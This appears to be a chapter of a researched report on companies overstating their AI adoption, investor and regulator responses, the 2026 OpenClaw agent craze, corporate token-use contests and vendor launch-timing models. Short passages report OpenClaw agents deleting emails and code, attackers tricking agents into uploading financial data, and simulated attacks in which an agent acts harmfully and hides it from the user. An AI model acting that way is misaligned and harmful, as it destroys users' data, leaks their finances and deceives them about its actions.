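AI walk = 100 × positions whose description includes an AI term / all positions with descriptions in the previous quarter

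On average, AI staff made up 0.39 percent of employees, or about 39 people in a company of 10,000. This measure seems to reflect real investment, because companies with more AI staff later produced more AI patents, while companies that only talked about AI did not.

Companies that talked more about AI had more AI staff than other companies, partly because large, well-funded companies do more of both. When Li compared each company with itself over time, an increase in talk about AI did not predict an increase in AI staff in any of the next eight quarters. The estimates were close to zero. For a company with 10,000 positions, an increase in talk of one standard deviation was associated with less than one extra AI employee.

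Before 2019, companies that talked more about AI went on to hire more AI staff, but this pattern disappeared after 2019. This is possibly because talking about AI became fashionable and required little commitment, or because companies could buy AI instead of building their own.

Li's measures cannot distinguish between these explanations because they cover only AI that companies develop themselves. An insurer might announce its own claims model, then drop the project and buy an agent from a vendor. Li would record talk without hiring, even though the insurer now relies on AI more than it had planned to. A company that hired its whole team before mentioning it on a call would also show no later increase in hiring. In a 2026 conference poster, Li addresses this second problem by measuring talk about future plans, and again finds that it does not predict hiring. Li counts 246 cases between 2016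 and mid-2022 in which a company announced such plans and then hired no AI staff for two years.

### What investors reward

Investors initially reward companies for talking about AI. The table gives Li's 2025 estimates of how much more a company's shares returned, relative to the market, for each additional standard deviation of AI talk or AI staffing. The middle column adds two of Li's estimates to show the result for companies with no AI staff in the following four quarters.

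| Period after the earnings announcement | More talk, with some AI staff | More talk, with no AI staff | More AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days around it | +0.25% | +0.13% | −0.32% |
| 180 days | +0.9% | 0.0% | +5.4% |
| 270 days | +1.5% | −0.6% | +24.2% |
| 360 days | +1.4% | −1.2% | +25.2% |

Investors' initial reaction to AI staffing is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap between companies that talk about AI and hire for it and companies that only talk about it is also indistinguishable from zero for the first 180 days, but it is clear by 270 days. Investors seem to need most of a year to tell the two groups apart.

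The 25% gain associated with AI staff is too large to credit to hiring alone, since companies with good prospects can also afford to hire. In Li's poster, the gain is 9.3% after a year, and the eventual loss from talk is 1.9%. The size of these effects therefore depends heavily on how Li defines the measures, but in both versions the gains from talk come sooner than the gains from staff.

One standard deviation in talk about AI is about three sentences in a speech, while one standard deviation in AI staffing is more than 120 extra people in a company of 10,000. According to signalling theory, investors should ignore claims that a weak company can make as easily as a strong one, but in the short run they do not.

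Investors may have been harder to impress in the past. Basnet, Elias and colleagues, in *Analyzing the market’s reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, classified by hand the mentions of AI in US companies' annual reports from 2005 to 2018. About 60% described concrete plans, and a company's market value rose after it first disclosed such plans. Vague or irrelevant mentions had no effect. The high share of concrete plans fits Li's finding that talk had more substance before 2019, although annual reports and earnings calls may attract different kinds of claims.

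Basnet and colleagues also found that companies lost value relative to their peers if they stayed silent or vague while competitors disclosed concrete plans. This was a real penalty for seeming to be behind, but it may not have been for image alone, because investors may have correctly judged that those companies would lose business.

Executives' pay helps explain which companies exaggerate about AI. Li compared companies whose chief executives gained most from a rising share price with those whose chief executives gained least. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the first group increased its talk about AI by about 0.9 standard deviations more than the second, with little or no difference in AI staffing. Li also reports in a poster that companies talked much more about AI in the week before they sold new shares, and that investors rewarded such talk about seven times as much then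 as at other times.

A company that exaggerates its AI just before selling shares has a clear financial reason to impress an audience, and its executives may not care whether anyone admires them. Data on how companies talk about AI are therefore strong evidence that they manage their image, but weak evidence that they value status for its own sake.

### Pressure from rivals

Competition appears to increase both real investment and exaggeration. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, measures the pressure on a company by dividing its competitors' research spending over the past five years by its own, giving more weight to competitors with similar products. Ju ranks each company against its peers from 1 to 10 on how much it says about its AI investment, and again on its share of AI-skilled employees. Ju measures exaggeration as the first rank minus the second, so a company that ranks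 9 for talk and 4 for staff scores 5.

An increase of one standard deviation in pressure raised this score by about 0.8. Companies under pressure hired more AI staff, but they increased their talk by more. The result held when Ju tested whether pressure was the cause, using research tax credits that US states gave to a company's rivals elsewhere. These credits lead the rivals to spend more on research without directly changing the company's own spending.

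Rivals' research is a commercial threat, so the extra hiring looks like a sound response to competition. The extra talk looks more like concern for image, though Ju notes that a company may also exaggerate to discourage new competitors. Rivals' research can therefore lead to both the hiring and the talk, and a survey answer such as "pressure from competitors" may accurately describe the reason for each.

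A negative score means that a company plays down its use of AI, for example to keep rivals from learning its methods. Ju calls this "AI hushing". Announcements can therefore understate adoption as well as overstate it, and such a company may be relying heavily on an agent that outsiders know nothing about.

Studies of Chinese listed companies find a similar gap between words and investment. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) followed non-financial companies from 2018 to mid-2025. It measures talk as the frequency of AI terms in financial reports multiplied by an exaggeration score, which an AI model assigned based on investor slides. Its measure of investment combines patents, spending on AI assets and the pay of technical staff. Talk did not predict later investment, and the gap was wider at companies that had trouble raising money. Share prices rose for three to six months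 and fell over the following six.

Wen and Guo's result is weaker evidence about ordinary announcements than it seems. They built exaggeration into their measure of talk, so it is not surprising that the companies with the highest scores failed to follow through. The pattern in share prices is more informative because it resembles the American one in a market with different investors and rules.

Chinese lenders also became less generous to companies that exaggerated their work on AI. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, identified companies that wrote more about AI than their patents would predict. Before 2021 these companies borrowed more cheaply than others. After the Chinese government made AI a national priority in its 14th Five-Year Plan in 2021, these companies' borrowing costs rose by at least 0.125 percentage points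 relative to other companies', or 1.25 million yuan a year on a debt of one billion yuan. Xu and colleagues suggest that the plan led lenders to check claims about AI more carefully.

The companies that talked about AI more than their patents supported were also more likely to receive government subsidies for innovation and to break regulations later. Subsidies are another material reward for appearing advanced. However, patents measure invention, and a company that buys all its AI from vendors may use it heavily without filing a patent.

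### Less use, less exposure

A false announcement that a company has deployed AI can be safer for its customers than a true one. Suppose 100 insurers announce that AI agents now settle claims, but only 20 let the agents do so without a human check. If each insurer handles 10,000 claims a year and the agents get 1% of them wrong, policyholders suffer 2,000 wrong decisions a year. They would suffer 10,000 if every announcement were true.

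Some purchases also go unused without anyone intending it. Brejlová describes a logistics company that developed AI for planning delivery routes. Its dispatchers stopped using the system within a week because they had to copy its results into the invoicing software by hand.

But companies sometimes do use the AI they adopt for show. In WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 97% of the executives said their company had deployed AI agents in the past year, and 52% of the employees were using them. These figures are probably too high for companies in general, since WRITER surveyed only employees who already used generative AI and executives whose companies allowed it. "Deployed" may also mean anything from a small trial to a system that acts unchecked. Even so, most of the executives who called their strategy a show must have worked at companies that had deployed agents. A strategy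 that is only for show may even be more dangerous than none if it leaves staff using agents without guidance.

WRITER's survey suggests that some companies deploy AI agents before they are ready to control them. WRITER reports that 36% of companies had no formal plan for supervising agents, and 35% of executives were not very confident that they could stop an agent that was causing damage. WRITER sells tools for controlling agents, so it has a reason to publicise these results, but executives also have little to gain by admitting such weaknesses.

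Companies can get employees to use the AI they talk about by pressuring them. In the same survey, 77% of executives said that employees who refused to become proficient in AI would not be considered for promotion or leadership, and 60% planned to lay off those who couldn't or wouldn't use it. An employee who faces dismissal will use the tool whether or not it is reliable. If the company checks only how much employees use AI, they also have little reason to spend time looking for the AI's mistakes.

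Pressure to use AI can also lead employees to use it without their employer's knowledge. Two-thirds of the executives believed that an employee's use of an unapproved AI tool had already caused a data leak or security breach at their company. A company that demands AI use without supplying a suitable tool may come to rely on one it never chose or tested.

A company that buys an AI tool for show can end up using one it would never have bought for the work itself. Suppose an AI assistant costs $30 per employee each month, saves $20 worth of time and causes mistakes that cost the company $10. The company would lose $20 a month per employee by buying it. But once it has paid for a year, perhaps to impress investors, it is $10 a month better off using the assistant than leaving it idle. It still has this reason to use the assistant if the mistakes also cost customers $15, even though using it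 then does more harm than good overall.

The effect is weaker when vendors charge per use, because the company saves money by not using the tool. It also depends on the company having some use for the product, but the company can look for one after signing. The law firm Honigman, for example, adopted Harvey before deciding what to use it for.

Public promises can work like contracts, because an executive who has told investors that agents will handle half of all customer calls by next year will have to explain any shortfall. Ju suggests that managers may justify exaggeration to themselves as a way to attract the money they need to catch up with their own claims. Li's data show little sign of companies catching up after 2019, but would not capture any that did so by buying AI from a vendor.

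### Penalties for false claims

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish companies for lying to investors about AI. In 2024 it charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with making false or misleading claims about their own use of AI. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), the firms settled for a total of $400,000.

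A company that cares only about money will exaggerate if

G > πF

where G is what it gains, π is the chance that a regulator catches it and F is the penalty. In Li's 2025 estimates, a standard deviation more talk raises a company's market value by about 0.25% at first. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $25 million. If the chance of getting caught were 5%, the penalty would have to be $500 million to cancel the gain.

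That comparison overstates the temptation. If the company's claims are unfounded, the gain fades within a year, so it mainly benefits people who sell their shares before then. But a company that issues new shares can keep the gain. Li's poster implies a gain of about 1.4% around share offerings, or $7 million on a $500 million offering. The SEC would presumably also seek a larger penalty from a large listed company than it did from two advisers.

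Executives may fear a personal charge more than a fine that shareholders pay. The SEC (2026) reports that two-thirds of the standalone cases it brought in the year to September 2026 included charges against at least one individual. Shareholders can also sue. Ju finds that class actions over AI washing are concentrated among companies that score high for exaggeration, which suggests that private lawsuits tend to target the companies that exaggerate.

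The chance of an SEC case may have fallen. The agency filed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds that year and obtained orders for $1.095 billion. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) describes these totals as a continued decline, but the law firm warns clients not to conclude that the risk is lower. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the enforcement division has lost hundreds of employees in two years.

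Prentice (2026), in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reported in October that the SEC was examining what AI companies tell investors. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that SEC lawyers are also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. Companies that keep quiet about their use of AI could therefore get into trouble too.

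Enforcement probably changes the kind of exaggeration more than the amount. The SEC can check a claim that an AI system chooses a fund's investments, but it would struggle to disprove a claim that AI will make a company more productive. SEC staff said in 2024 that they would consider whether companies had a reasonable basis for their claims about AI's prospects, but this guidance created no new obligations. A cautious company can keep most of the benefit of exaggerating by replacing specific claims with the vague enthusiasm that the Financial Times found on many earnings calls.

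Stricter enforcement of rules against false claims of AI use could also increase the public's exposure to unreliable systems. A company that has announced an agent it barely uses can comply by withdrawing the claim, which may lower its share price, or by using the agent more. Using it more satisfies the rule even if the agent often fails, because the rule does not require the agent to work well.

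A rule requiring companies to report the results of using AI would do more for safety. In December 2025 an SEC advisory committee recommended that companies report separately on how AI affects their internal operations and their consumers, where the effects matter to investors. The recommendation is not binding, EconoTimes notes. If the SEC adopted it and required the reports to include error rates, a company could no longer satisfy investors merely by having an AI agent.

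## Two adoption booms of 2026: OpenClaw and the contest to use the most tokens

Most companies buy AI privately, which is one reason their motives are hard to establish. But two episodes in 2026 happened largely in public. In the first, people rushed to install OpenClaw, a free AI agent whose creator had said it was not finished. In the second, American companies treated heavy use of AI as a sign of a good employee. Enthusiasm for both faded within months, so we can examine why people stopped as well as why they started.

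### OpenClaw's first weeks

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under an earlier name. It connects an AI model of the user's choice to the user's computer, files, email and other accounts. The user sends an instruction through a chat app such as WhatsApp, and the agent carries it out, often while the user is doing something else. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, explain that an agent that misunderstands its user can permanently destroy files, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. According to Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, OpenClaw agents have deleted emails and code libraries, and attackers have tricked other agents into uploading financial information.

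Few people outside programming circles had heard of OpenClaw before the last week of January 2026. Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices, then saw the number of copies exposed to the public internet rise from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, as of 31 January (*OpenClaw in the Wild*). Steinberger had designed the program to accept connections only from the user's own machine unless the user changed the settings. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports that the security company Bitsight found more than 30,000 different exposed copies between 27 January and 8 February. The largest daily jump came just after Google searches for the program's original name peaked.

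These figures don't measure how many people used OpenClaw or how many suffered a break-in. They leave out people who kept the agent on a private machine, and most of the copies Censys found still required an access code. Cruz considers that weak protection, because the program accepted very poor passwords and some users had disabled other safeguards to reach their agent from anywhere. Bitsight also traced some exposed copies to organisations in healthcare, finance, insurance and government.

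Steinberger had written that "Most non-techies should not install this", and the program displayed security warnings during installation. Cruz believes that most people clicked through them because they wanted the latest trendy tool, but Cruz was counting machines, so this is a guess about motives. The warnings do show that many people adopted OpenClaw before anyone had demonstrated that it was safe, and that they could have known this.

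Trying OpenClaw was still a sensible choice for some of them, such as a programmer who ran it on an old laptop with no important accounts attached. Cruz notes that many people seem to have bought a Mac mini, a small Apple desktop computer, just to run the free program. They could have done so to follow a fashion or as a precaution. Chinese authorities later advised people to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated or isolated machine.

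### "Raising lobsters" in China

OpenClaw's logo is a lobster, and people in China called using it "raising a lobster". On 6 March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the company's engineers install the program on their laptops. Gordon reports that they included students, retirees and office workers. Xiong reports in *Raising Claws* that freelancers charged 100 to 200 yuan to install it remotely and 500 yuan ($72) or more for a home visit.

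The companies that helped people install OpenClaw could sell services to its users. Each copy needs an AI model, and many users also rent a server to run it on. Model companies charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of a word, and agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. According to Taipei Times (2026), the craze came at the right moment for Chinese AI companies, which had spent months in a price war. Tencent, Huawei, Moonshot AI and others soon released their own versions. City News Service reports that shares in the cloud companies UCloud and QingCloud rose 20% in one day, the maximum allowed.

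Local governments also offered incentives, according to a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, offered subsidies of up to 2 million yuan a year to companies that bought or built agents based on OpenClaw, and the city of Changshu offered free installation and training.

A person who installed OpenClaw in Shenzhen that March may therefore have been responding to free help, a subsidy or an advertising campaign. Drug salesmen made it similarly hard to tell whether doctors who adopted tetracycline were copying one another. The queue is also weaker evidence of a craze than it looks, because the people in it were getting a free service that would otherwise have cost them at least 100 yuan. An executive quoted by City News Service said that 99% of the public did not have OpenClaw.

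### Warnings that did not stop the rush

China's industry ministry warned on 5 February that some people were running OpenClaw with weak security settings, according to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*. More warnings followed in March:

- On 10 March the national cyber emergency centre said that attackers could easily take full control of a user's system once they had gained access, as Liao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, report.
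- On 11 March a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts" for users (Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026)).
- In the same week the central government told state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers (Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*).
- On 22 March the emergency centre and an industry association advised individuals to keep sensitive personal data away from the agent altogether (Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

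Installation events continued into April. Longgang held an "OpenClaw conference" on 14 March, where Moonshot AI's engineers installed the program for free, and Tencent held more events on 21 March and 3 April.

A status motive would explain this persistence, but other motives would explain it nearly as well. Most of the warnings explained how to use OpenClaw more safely and did not tell the public to avoid it. They also concerned security, and a user who wants to save time may care more about whether the agent gets the work done. Someone who receives a warning from one level of government and a subsidy from another may reasonably conclude that the danger is manageable.

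The organisations with the most to lose held back. Liao and Chen found that banks strictly limited access to OpenClaw on their internal networks, although some brokerages tried it for organising data and writing reports. In February, Fortune (2026) expected large companies to adopt it slowly. The rush therefore put individuals and small firms at more risk than institutions with regulators and security departments. Individuals were also the least able to judge that risk. Liao and Chen cite a developer whose friend reportedly exposed a browser to the internet while using OpenClaw and found fraudulent charges on a credit card a few days later.

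### Why people installed it

Du (2026), in *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, surveyed 436 people who had used the program. On average, they rated its advantages over other tools at 3.85 out of 5 and their intention to keep using it at 3.90. Those who thought it more useful and more intelligent viewed it more favourably, and those who viewed it more favourably were more likely to want to keep using it.

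This seems to support expected usefulness, but Du asked no questions about status, novelty or pressure from other people, so the survey could not have found those motives. Du also asked people about continuing to use OpenClaw, not about why they had installed it. Anyone who had tried it for show and lost interest would have been less likely to answer the survey.

Ma and colleagues collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April that mentioned OpenClaw. They used a language model to pick out first-hand accounts and judge whether each writer described getting what they valued from the agent. Writers did so in 67.7% of the posts about how well the agent did its tasks, but in only 35.3% of those about keeping track of what it spent, the lowest share for any of the 18 aspects examined.

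The Reddit users in the study were giving OpenClaw real work and noticing the results, so they had not installed it purely for display. But people rarely write about a program they never opened, so the study would miss most of those who did install it purely for display. Reddit users are also not representative of the retirees who queued in Shenzhen.

Interviews provide more direct evidence of motives, though from only a few people. An official in an eastern Chinese province told Nikkei Asia that many local policies on OpenClaw were "simply following the trend". Her city had set up an AI task force with nine working groups and was preparing OpenClaw policies, although she thought the province had little foundation for an AI industry. She said officials had to talk about AI constantly, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind".

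This is an unusually frank admission of concern for image. That concern seems to have shaped what the official's government promoted, but not which AI tools its own staff used. The government had pushed the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier, but by March 2026 its staff mostly used Doubao, a rival from ByteDance, because they found it better suited to their daily work.

Chen Hao, a humanities student who works in his university's career office, describes people who worry that employers will exclude them if they can't keep up with AI. "This isn't just FOMO" (fear of missing out), he says in Sixth Tone's *The Enthusiasm and Anxiety Behind China’s OpenClaw Craze*. If these people are right about employers, learning to use an agent makes sense even if the agent is unreliable.

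Other users simply liked what OpenClaw did. Wang, a content director at a Chinese technology company, asked it on his way home how he could make money by writing articles on WeChat. By the time he got home, it had produced a ten-page manual, whose quality he described to Nikkei Asia as "extremely good". He was praising the manual rather than any income from following it. An impressive first result can persuade a user that an agent is useful long before there is any evidence that its advice works.

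Novelty also seems to have been a motive. Jan Wuppermann of the technology company NTT Data told Gordon that he often heard the same attitude from Chinese friends: "It's there anyway, I may as well use it." Such a weak motive is enough when a product is free and someone else will install it. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) argues that the boom was mainly structural, not cultural, citing cheap AI models, competition between cloud companies and government support. These factors explain why so many people in China could act on their motives, but not what the motives were.

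Status is the hardest of the five motives to isolate here. Other people cannot see an agent on a home computer, but some participants at the Shenzhen events wore lobster hats and posed for photographs. People who paid a stranger 200 yuan to install the program remotely offer a rough comparison. Someone who only wanted to be seen taking part had little reason to do that, although they could still tell their friends about it afterwards. If records of use showed that people who attended public events gave up OpenClaw much sooner than those who paid for private installation, that would suggest that being seen was part of the motive.

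### What the fall in interest proves

By September, OpenClaw was out of fashion in China. The most detailed account is *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026) ("The father of the lobster is trapped in the lobster"), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). It gives three measures of the decline, two from GitHub, where programmers share code and can "star" projects they like, and one from npm, which distributes software packages.

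| Measure | During the boom | By late August |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to OpenClaw's GitHub page | About 28.8 million at the peak | Under 10 million |
| New GitHub stars | 5,900 a day in February and March | About 800 a week |
| Downloads from npm | Over 1.5 million a week in mid-March | Back to the level before the boom |

New stars fell by 98%, but this exaggerates the loss of users. A person can star a project only once, so new stars become rare once most interested programmers have given one. Downloads include updates, so they depend partly on how often the project publishes releases. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) says that the project published 106 releases in 230 days and then none for nearly seven weeks before the end of August. Downloads would have dropped in those weeks even if every user had stayed. Together, the three measures leave little doubt that interest collapsed,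 but they don't show how many people stopped using the agent.

One explanation is that OpenClaw was a passing fashion and early adopters left it for a newer product, Hermes Agent, which another developer released in late February. By August, Hermes was gaining nearly 9,000 stars a week, and enthusiasts had a slogan about moving from raising lobsters to raising horses, their nickname for Hermes.

But people who wanted a dependable agent also had good reason to switch to Hermes. It was easier to install, ran in a protected environment and asked for approval before running dangerous commands. OpenClaw often crashed without restarting and lost track of earlier instructions in long conversations. Users did not tire of agents in general, either. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's agent Codex passed 5 million weekly users in June, and that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, put Codex's active users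 at 20 million in August. Part of that growth probably came from OpenAI's decision in July to build Codex into its ChatGPT desktop app.

OpenClaw also became more expensive. Most users had been running it on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through ordinary monthly subscriptions. Anthropic changed its terms in February to forbid this, and on 4 April it told subscribers they would have to pay separately for use through OpenClaw and similar tools. According to 虎嗅网, this doubled the cost. Steinberger, who had by then joined OpenAI, later said he had made a strategic mistake by tuning the program so closely to Anthropic's models.

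The higher price cannot fully explain the decline, because downloads peaked in mid-March, about three weeks before Anthropic's notice, and many people in China were using versions that ran on Chinese models. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, attributes the decline there to the difficulty of getting started and the cost of tokens. Difficulty alone cannot explain the change, because installation was just as hard in February, when people paid others to do it for them. But the difficulty could have kept new users away once the keenest had joined and rivals offered something simpler.

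Fear probably also played some part. Freelancers who had charged to install OpenClaw were soon charging to remove it. Users who were merely bored with a free program could have stopped opening it, so paying to remove it suggests they were worried about what it might do or spend. Gordon connects the removals with people who became nervous about giving an agent access to their entire lives.

Researchers with access to usage records could use the change in Anthropic's terms to tell these explanations apart. They could compare people who ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription with people who ran it on other models, before and after 4 April. If cost drove the decline, the first group should have left much faster. If OpenClaw had gone out of fashion, both groups should have left at similar rates, with the earliest adopters leaving first.

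The project responded at the end of August by releasing OpenClaw 2.0, a thorough rewrite. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* (2026) reports that Steinberger had made security the main priority for the project's future. But Rudolph, the project's community manager, says that the team at first set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, and that the work then spread to everything else, including security.

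The new version hides passwords and keys from the AI model and blocks settings that would expose the agent to the internet without a login. The project also published the results of 272,000 simulated attacks, counting an attack as successful only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. The success rate was 0.5% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Careful adopters would have wanted such figures in January. During the boom, the project had published a new version about every two days, which left little time to test any of them.

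### The contest to use the most tokens

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted both booms. He told an audience in 2026 that "Every company in the world today needs to have an OpenClaw strategy", according to *OpenClaw Threat*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin. He also said that "if your $500K engineer isn’t burning $250K in tokens, something is wrong". Nvidia's chips process those tokens, so Huang had a financial interest in both pieces of advice.

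ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), an Associated Press report from July, describes how Silicon Valley executives came to treat high token use as a sign of a high-performing employee. Using as many tokens as possible became known as "tokenmaxxing". Meta held an internal competition that rewarded token use, and other companies ranked employees on leaderboards, which Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, calls "a status game". Constantin places the leaderboards around June 2025, while the Associated Press dates the height of the fad to spring 2026. Both could be right if companies started counting tokens some time before executives started boasting about them.

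Companies had begun to pull back by June. Amazon scrapped its leaderboard, AT&T limited some employees' access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and Meta, Uber and Walmart also moved to cap spending. Constantin reports that the companies most devoted to AI were spending $7,500 per employee each month, or $90,000 a year, a little over a third of what Huang had recommended for a highly paid engineer.

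Even modest use becomes expensive in a large company. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain & Company gave the Associated Press the example of a business with 20,000 developers who each use $200 worth of tokens a month, for a total of $4 million a month. Wang said her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month, and at that rate the bill would reach $32 million a month within half a year.

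The contests came close to a test of the status motive, because employers made AI use visible and employees responded by using more. In Almog's study, workers who were watched used AI less, but the employers running these contests admired heavy use instead of penalising it. However, employees might also have used more AI because they expected a high ranking to bring a prize, a promotion or protection from layoffs. The contests therefore show that employers can reward AI use itself, but not how much of the response came from a desire for status.

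Employers may also have had a practical reason to encourage use. People learn what a new tool can do by trying it, and a ranking is an easy way to overcome reluctance. Companies that feared falling behind rivals had another reason to hurry. Such a company would be sensible to pay for some waste at first, then cut back once its staff had learned which uses were worthwhile. It is therefore hard to tell from the caps whether companies had recognized a mistake or finished an experiment.

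However, token use is a poor signal of ability in Spence's sense. The employer pays for the tokens, so a weak engineer can use as many as a strong one. An executive who looks only at the ranking cannot tell an engineer who directs ten agents well from one who leaves ten agents running overnight for no purpose.

### What the contests rewarded and why they ended

A ranking by tokens also gives employees a reason not to check the agents' work. Suppose an engineer needs 10 minutes to set an agent a task and 50 minutes to check the result, and each task uses a million tokens. In an eight-hour day, the engineer can complete 8 tasks with checking or start 48 without it, so skipping the checks raises the engineer's score from 8 million tokens to 48 million. If the agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of tasks, the engineer who skips the checks passes on two or three serious mistakes a day.

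How often this happened is unknown. The public complaints were about waste. Vincent Gusdorf of Moody's Ratings said it was very easy to use AI to create things that nobody needs. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said businesses were furious about paying for tokens that created no value. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that customers were handing over their data as well as their money. Palantir and Microsoft both sell their own products to the same customers. None of the three men gave a count of errors.

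Total token use is a poor measure of how much unreliable work reached the public, because a report that nobody reads may take as many tokens to produce as code that a company releases without review.

Companies pulled back because of the cost, and their reported reasons don't suggest that unreliability was to blame. A spending cap reduces careful use as much as careless use. It may even discourage companies from having a second AI system check the first one's work, since the check also uses tokens. Many companies have also looked for tools that send easier requests to cheaper models. That makes sense for routine emails, but the cheaper models are less capable, and someone has to judge correctly which requests are easy.

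A check that depends on cost may also be temporary. Constantin notes that companies' AI bills tripled even as the price of each token collapsed, because agents call a model many times to complete one task. If prices fell faster than use grew, companies could afford to reward heavy use again even if agents were no more reliable. The boom also raised revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI, which earned the same whether or not the tokens were useful. Customers eventually pushed back, mostly by asking for lower bills.

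### How much two cases can establish

These cases are good evidence that concern for image can influence the adoption of AI. An official admitted that it did, and several large companies treated heavy AI use as a sign of merit. The OpenClaw case also shows that many people will give an agent access to their accounts even when its creator has publicly advised most of them not to.

We cannot tell from these cases how common status-driven adoption is, because journalists write about crazes rather than ordinary purchases. Suppose 1,000 companies adopt an AI agent, 50 of them for show, and each of those 50 is 20 times as likely to make the news as each of the others. About half of the news stories would be about companies that adopted for show, though these are only 5% of the total.

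The cases also can't show what would have happened without the booms. Many of the people who installed OpenClaw in March might have tried a rival in the summer, when agents were easier to install and had better safeguards. For them, the boom would have brought adoption forward by a few months, and the harm it caused would be whatever went wrong in those months. Others might have installed OpenClaw in March anyway, because it was free and could do things that chatbots couldn't.

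Estimating the effect would require a comparison group. For OpenClaw, researchers could compare the number of installations and security incidents in Longgang with those in similar districts that offered no subsidies or installation events. For the token contests, a company such as Meta could compare teams that took part with similar teams that did not, measuring how much AI-written code each team released without review and how often that code failed.

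## Models of how vendors respond to impatient buyers

Vendors may go on testing their products even if many customers buy AI for show, because launching early loses some customers as well as winning others, and failures cost money. Economists who have modelled this choice disagree about whether competition makes AI products safer or more dangerous, largely because they make different assumptions about who pays when something goes wrong.

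### An illustration with two vendors

The numbers in this example are invented. Two vendors are about to release competing AI agents. Each can rush (launch now) or test (launch later, after fixing most of the failures). The market is worth 100. A share s of buyers takes whichever agent launches first, and the rest take the tested one. If both vendors make the same choice, they split the market equally. A vendor that rushes expects failures to cost it L in refunds, lawsuits and lost contracts.

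If 70% of buyers are impatient and L is 10, each vendor earns the following:

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor tests | 50 | 30 |
| Vendor rushes | 60 | 40 |

A vendor earns 10 more by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had tested.

More generally, a vendor whose rival tests earns 100s − L by rushing and 50 by testing. A vendor whose rival rushes earns 50 − L by rushing and 100(1 − s) by testing. In both cases rushing pays if

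s > 0.5 + L/100

When L is 10, rushing is worthwhile if more than 60% of buyers are impatient. If L rises to 25, the threshold rises to 75%, so rushing is no longer worthwhile when 70% of buyers are impatient, and both vendors test.

The vendors respond to s in the same way whether buyers want the newest agent for status, for novelty, or because each month without it costs them money. The reason for the buyers' impatience does affect how easily s can fall, because a convincing failure rate is more likely to sway buyers in an informational cascade than buyers who want to look advanced.

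With only two vendors, impatient buyers must be a majority before rushing pays, even if failures cost the vendor nothing. With more vendors, a smaller share of impatient buyers is enough. Suppose there are five vendors, half of buyers are impatient and L is still 10. Two vendors then rush and earn 15 each, while three test and earn about 17 each, and none of them would gain by switching. Impatient buyers in this market get rushed products, but the other buyers can still find tested ones.

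The example leaves out harm to people who neither made nor bought the agents. If each rushed agent does 40 worth of damage to them, rushing becomes much worse for society, but the vendors' earnings and choices stay the same.

It also leaves out repeat purchases, which can either discourage or encourage rushing. Suppose buyers choose again a year later. If they have all learned which agent is reliable and can switch freely, a vendor that rushed against a careful rival earns 60 in the first year and nothing in the second, when it could have earned 50 in each year by testing. But if switching is too much trouble, the same vendor keeps its customers and earns 60 in the first year and 70 in the second.

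Finally, a vendor can often repair software after release, although a repair cannot restore customer records that the software has already deleted. The ability to make repairs lowers L and makes an early launch more reasonable, as long as users notice and report failures.

### Launch now or test first

None of the published models discussed below includes a buyer who wants status. In some of them, vendors gain from releasing early, and status-seeking buyers could increase that gain.

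*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) contains the closest published model to the two-vendor example. Two firms each choose between deploying an AI system immediately and running a beta test, which gives imperfect evidence of whether the system is safe. Deployment reveals for certain whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe system in the next period, but it pays for only part of the harm done in the meantime. A firm that deploys first gets a larger market share than one that follows.

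Choi and colleagues attribute this head start to several causes: early users supply data that improves the system, a vendor with a better model can use it to develop the next one faster, and customers find it costly to switch. Buyers who want the newest product would add to this advantage.

The model can produce a race to the bottom, in which both firms deploy at once although they would earn more in total by waiting. A race is more likely if the head start is large, or if the two systems rest on similar methods and therefore tend to be safe or unsafe together. A head start matters most when both systems turn out to be safe, because a rival with an unsafe system would have to leave the market anyway.

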